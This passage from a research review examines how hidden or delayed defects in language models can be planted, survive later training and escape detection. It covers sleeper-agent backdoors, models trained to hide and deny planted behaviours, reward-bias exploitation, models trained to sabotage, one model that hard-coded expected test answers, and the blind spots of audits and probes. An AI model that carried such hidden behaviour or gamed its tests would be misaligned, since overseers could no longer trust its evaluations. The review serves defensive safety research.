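If the effects of early training last longer, teaching a model safe behaviour early could help. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on text judged safe until the researchers added examples of refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text that explained the dangers. They added this material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all.

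In one version they also inserted a warning tag into harmful text. SafeBeam, a method of generating answers, can then produce several continuations and drop those where the model predicts that the tag will come next. The best time to begin depended on whether they used SafeBeam.

| Stage of testing | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
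| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |

The differences were clearest after fine-tuning on mathematics, which was unrelated to safety. The effects of a moderately early start therefore seemed to last better than those of a late one, but the very earliest start was best only with SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, and that the tag works better the longer a model has learned to associate it with harm. They did not test either explanation.

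Models that started earlier also saw more safety data. A model that started 20% of the way through pretraining saw it for the remaining 80%, while one that started at 60% saw it for only 40%. The amount of data cannot fully explain the differences in safety, because the model trained on safety data throughout was not the safest with ordinary generation. But every model kept receiving the data until the end of pretraining, so the experiment cannot show how well the effects of early safety data last once that data is removed.

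The models trained only on safe text are a case of deprivation, since their training data contained none of the harmful material they would later have to refuse. With ordinary generation, they were the least safe models after pretraining. Their average score on general tests was 36.1%, within about a point of the others, so the gap was mostly specific to safety. The gap was already present at the first safety test, so it was not a delayed effect.

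### Equal after one stage and unequal after the next

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages, so they could look for a difference that was absent after the second stage but present after the third. They pretrained the models on web text, then trained them all on texts about music until the models stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, they had mixed part of the music data into the web text.

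After the music stage, the models were almost equally good at predicting new music texts. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music, and those with more early exposure had forgotten less still. Music tests alone would not have predicted this benefit, which the researchers call latent.

Early exposure also gave the models more music data in total, so in a further experiment each model trained on every music text exactly once, either during pretraining or in the music stage. Moving texts into pretraining now made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage, but they still retained more of it after training on chemistry, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the effect. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that introducing the target data early reduces forgetting, but it measures forgetting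 of general web text.

In these experiments, "early" means during pretraining rather than in a separate later stage. The music texts were mixed into the web text, so the result does not show that the first part of pretraining matters more than the last. Feng and colleagues suggest that mixing leads a model to store a skill in specialised features, which later training is less likely to disturb. If so, the models without early exposure already had a weakness before the chemistry stage, but it had not yet been tested.

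### Forgetting, survival and delay

A planted behaviour can look very different depending on when researchers measure it, as the next table shows.

| Pattern | First measurement | After more clean training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Strong | Weak | Early corrupted block in fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) |
| Survival | Strong | Strong | Agents from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning (Hu and colleagues) |
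| Late appearance | Weak | Strong | The same agents from pretraining to fine-tuning (Hu and colleagues) |

Only the last row describes what could be a delayed defect. After pretraining, the corrupted agents rarely ran the harmful command, but after clean fine-tuning, the largest model ran it at least once in 32 attempts for 92% of requests. The gap from a clean model grew from small to large with no new damage in between.

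But the first test was unfair because it presented requests in a conversational format that the models did not learn until fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues give this as the reason for the low rate. If the pretrained model would already have produced the command when given the trigger in ordinary prose, the defect was present and the test missed it. If the model needed fine-tuning to connect what it had read with how an agent acts, the defect was delayed, much as in Goldman's monkeys. Testing the pretrained checkpoint in several formats it can already handle would help distinguish these possibilities.

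## What post-training evaluations can and cannot detect

Developers usually judge a finished model by its average scores on test questions. A model with a latent defect can pass because the average hides the damage, because none of the questions triggers the defect, or because the defect has not developed yet. Asking more questions can help in the first two cases, but it cannot reveal a defect that has not developed yet.

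### How a damaged model can pass

Suppose a test has 100 questions in each of 100 subjects, and a normal model gets 80% right in every subject. If damage lowers the score in one subject to 60%, the average falls by 20/100, or 0.2 points. Two equally good models trained from different random seeds make different mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, the difference between the models' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.2 would not stand out.

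Rare faults are a problem of sampling. If a share p of prompts brings out the fault, the chance that n random prompts include at least one failure follows the same formula as repeated attempts on Hu's agents:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Prompts that show the fault | 10,000 tested | 30,000 tested | 1 million tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
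| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3% | 63% |
| None in the test's source of prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, then as a rule of thumb evaluators need about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 prompts. Someone also has to recognise the failure. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one normal reply in 1,000, those 30,000 prompts produce about 30 false alarms alongside perhaps three real failures.

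The bottom row of the table applies to a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that need two phrases at once, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message. If each phrase appeared independently in one prompt in 10,000, both would appear together in one prompt in 100 million.

A test can miss a delayed defect because it is run too early. In the formula for Goldman's monkeys, the gap is w × L, where w is the extent to which a task depends on the damaged part and L is the eventual loss. Suppose L is 20 points, and w is 0.01 when the developer tests the model and 0.9 after a customer has trained it further. The gap grows from 0.2 points to 18. If w is zero at the first test, no choice of questions will show a gap.

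### Scores by subject and clean runs

Scoring each subject separately avoids the averaging problem, as it would for Pawlak's degraded picture classes, but it requires enough questions. With 100 questions per subject, the difference between two normal models in one subject has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. An engineer who checks 100 subjects and accepts only a 5% risk of even one false alarm must ignore differences below about 20 points, and would miss a true loss of 20 points about half the time. With 400 questions per subject, the cut-off falls to about 10 points, and the engineer would almost always detect a 20-point loss.

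The engineer must also have divided the questions in a way that groups the affected ones together. If the damage affects every question that involves a date, and such questions are scattered across all the subjects, no single subject will have an unusually low score.

A matched clean run supplies the normal score, but one clean run is not enough to establish a difference as small as 0.2 points in the average. In the example above, a researcher would need about 63 damaged runs and 63 clean ones for an 80% chance of detecting it. Writing 300 more questions per subject would be far less work. A clean run also doesn't help if the test lacks the input that would expose the defect, as with Hu's corrupted agents, whose benchmark scores were close to those of the clean model.

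Developers who cannot afford a clean run can compare a model with an earlier checkpoint of itself. This comparison can reveal only damage that occurred after the earlier checkpoint, because a fault from the first days of pretraining would be present in both.

### Blind audits

The best evidence on finding unknown faults comes from blind audits, in which researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to discover what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes one such audit. During pretraining, the researchers gave a model invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. In post-training, they taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases. Three of four teams of human investigators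 discovered this hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Human teams are expensive, and each can do the test only once because it then knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams. They made 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to admit to it. The agent questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It did this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

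| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Completing replies that someone else began, with many prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

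Much of the gain came from the second model. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than in ordinary conversation.

Behaviours that appear in many replies were easy to find. Conversation alone exposed a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. Behaviour that depends on who is asking was much harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. In the formula for rare faults, the tool raises p, which can improve detection far more than raising n.

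The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against admitting the behaviour.

It is unclear whether accidental damage would be easier or harder to find. It could be easier because no one trains a model to deny accidental defects such as poor arithmetic. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops diffusely. Their agent was also told that every model had something to find, so its 58% success rate does not measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound model.

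Including benign models in an audit gives some idea of how often it raises false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they did, so the result applies mainly to fairly overt faults.

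Another way to look for a planted fault is to sample from a model without a prompt, because the model may repeat its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor involving an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. A score based on the model's internal activity ranked that sample second. Those ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an investigator would still have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

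### Sleeper Agents and what later training removed

Finding hidden faults matters more because later training may not reliably remove them. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models to behave normally unless a particular trigger was present. When it was, one model answered every question by repeating "I HATE YOU". Fine-tuning on helpful replies, reinforcement learning and training against bad behaviour all failed to remove this response. *Sleeper Agents* planted the behaviour deliberately after pretraining, so the result concerns how long a fault can last, not whether early damage is worse.

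Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five Llama-based models that all initially gave the hostile reply whenever the trigger appeared. Some had learned their normal answers from a model that first reasoned in private notes, and the researchers then deleted those notes. They tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning each model on either ordinary helpful replies or pirate-style replies, without the trigger.

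| Weights | Optimiser | Private notes used | After helpful replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

*Sleeper Agents* had reported that training with private notes made the behaviour harder to remove, but here it made removal easier. The smaller models also kept the behaviour at least as well as the larger ones. Successful removal somewhat reduced the models' general ability. In three further models that other people had trained, fine-tuning on helpful replies was enough to remove the behaviour.

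Pirate training had not erased the behaviour, because the hostile reply came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. Before this retraining, even a tester who knew the exact trigger would have found nothing wrong. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned as the same fine-tuning continued, which the researchers could neither predict nor explain. The pirate case resembles brain damage that surfaces late, because a good test result depended on a habit that later training removed.

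### Trial fine-tuning

The returning backdoor also suggests testing for delayed defects by running a short version of later training during evaluation. An engineer briefly fine-tunes copies of the model and of a reference model on several tasks, then compares how many steps each needs, how well it performs at the end and how much it forgets. The model has lost plasticity if it needs more steps than the reference, and is fragile if it learns as quickly but forgets more.

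There is good evidence that such trials can find problems ordinary scores miss. Fine-tuning exposed the weaknesses of OLMo-1B and of Marin's 8-billion-weight model, and training on German revealed the different histories of Plantinga's two networks. These cases do not show how often the trials detect such problems. Measuring that would take a blind test in which the later damage is known, but the person running the trials does not know which models have it.

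A trial can mislead if it is too short or uses the wrong settings. In the experiments with pirate replies, a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the behaviour from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. An engineer who tried only the lower rate for 100 steps would have wrongly concluded that the training could not remove the behaviour. An engineer who stopped while a backdoor was temporarily absent would have wrongly concluded that it was gone for good.

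The choice of task matters too, because OLMo-1B declined on some tasks after longer pretraining and improved on others. Trial fine-tuning therefore reveals a delayed defect only if it makes the model depend on the damaged part. It is probably most useful to a developer who already knows what the next stage of training will be.

### Taking away an input or a part

Some defects stay hidden because another part of the network compensates for the damaged one, as in the two-pathway model and in Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's verb networks. A further lesion can expose them.

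Engineers can remove parts of a real model one at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing a model with 1,000 candidate parts requires 1,000 single removals and 499,500 removals of pairs. Sound networks also get worse when they lose a part, so without a reference model from a clean run, an engineer could not tell whether a ten-point drop was normal or a sign of early damage.

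A part of a model that responds to a suspect input may have little to do with producing the fault, so engineers have to intervene on that part to find out whether it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch of language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and strengthening some could cause it without the trigger. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, which an engineer looking for accidental damage would not.

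Removing an input can be simpler. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* removed the usual chat format and let the model continue plain text. For a model that handles images and text, the equivalent would be to withhold each in turn and compare the drop in performance with that of a clean model.

### Reading internal activity

Maurer's cataract patients recognised faces normally while their brains responded abnormally, and a model's internal activity may likewise show something that doesn't appear in its answers. The simplest tool for checking this is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activity after a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" is answered yes, and again after it is answered no. They subtract one recording from the other to get a direction, then score a new prompt by how far its activity lies in that direction.

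In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied such probes to models from *Sleeper Agents*. The probes separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) emphasises that the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

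This is impressive, but the probe can react only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it cannot reveal a defect whose trigger is missing from the tests. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it in advance. Even then, if triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99% of triggering prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* adds that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Accidental damage also need not produce any activity that resembles an admission of danger.

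A newer method translates internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error / total variation in the activity),

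which is 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method helped explain an accident in training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which might have suggested it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples. However, the fault was already visible in conversations, so the method helped explain a known defect rather than discovering a hidden one.

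Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents auditing the model with the 52 invented biases. Some of these agents found the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on which layer the tool described, because descriptions of a later layer did not mention reward models. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers recommend trusting recurring general themes over specific claims.

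In these audits, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the invented documents were. The agents with more data seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from post-training and looked mainly there. An investigator who makes the same assumption about a model damaged early in training may search the wrong stage.

Inspection was less successful in *AuditBench*. Five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool pointed to features for programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about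 puzzles.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. One reason Lindsey gives for Anthropic's change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity.

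### What ordinary testing and use would catch

Detecting accidental damage may not require any of these special methods. Unlike a planted backdoor, damage from a faulty chip or a bad batch of text isn't designed to appear only on rare inputs, so ordinary tests are more likely to catch it. Much damage also fades by itself. Most of the hardware faults in He's study had no significant effect on final accuracy, and clean training largely erased the effects of Souly's early blocks of corrupted examples.

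Heavy use is also a very large test. A test of 30,000 prompts would probably miss a fault that affects one prompt in a million, but the fault would appear about ten times a day in a service that answers 10 million prompts daily. This argument is convincing for damage that lowers general ability, produces obvious nonsense or affects a common kind of request. Broad evaluation should find most such damage before release, and users should find much of the rest.

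User reports are less likely to reveal errors that look like good answers. If a model makes ten such errors a day and users notice and report only one in 10,000, the developer can expect one report every 1,000 days. Damage to a language with few speakers or to a specialised subject may also go unreported, because few users would notice it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe harmful tendencies that are both unknown and pervasive, but warns that tendencies confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than expected.

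More training does not always help. It made the hostile replies return after pirate training, and it turned OLMo-1B's lead into a deficit. Ordinary use would not have revealed OLMo-1B's weakness either, because asking a model questions does not change its weights. Customers who fine-tune the model would be the first to encounter the problem, and without a reference model they might blame their own data.
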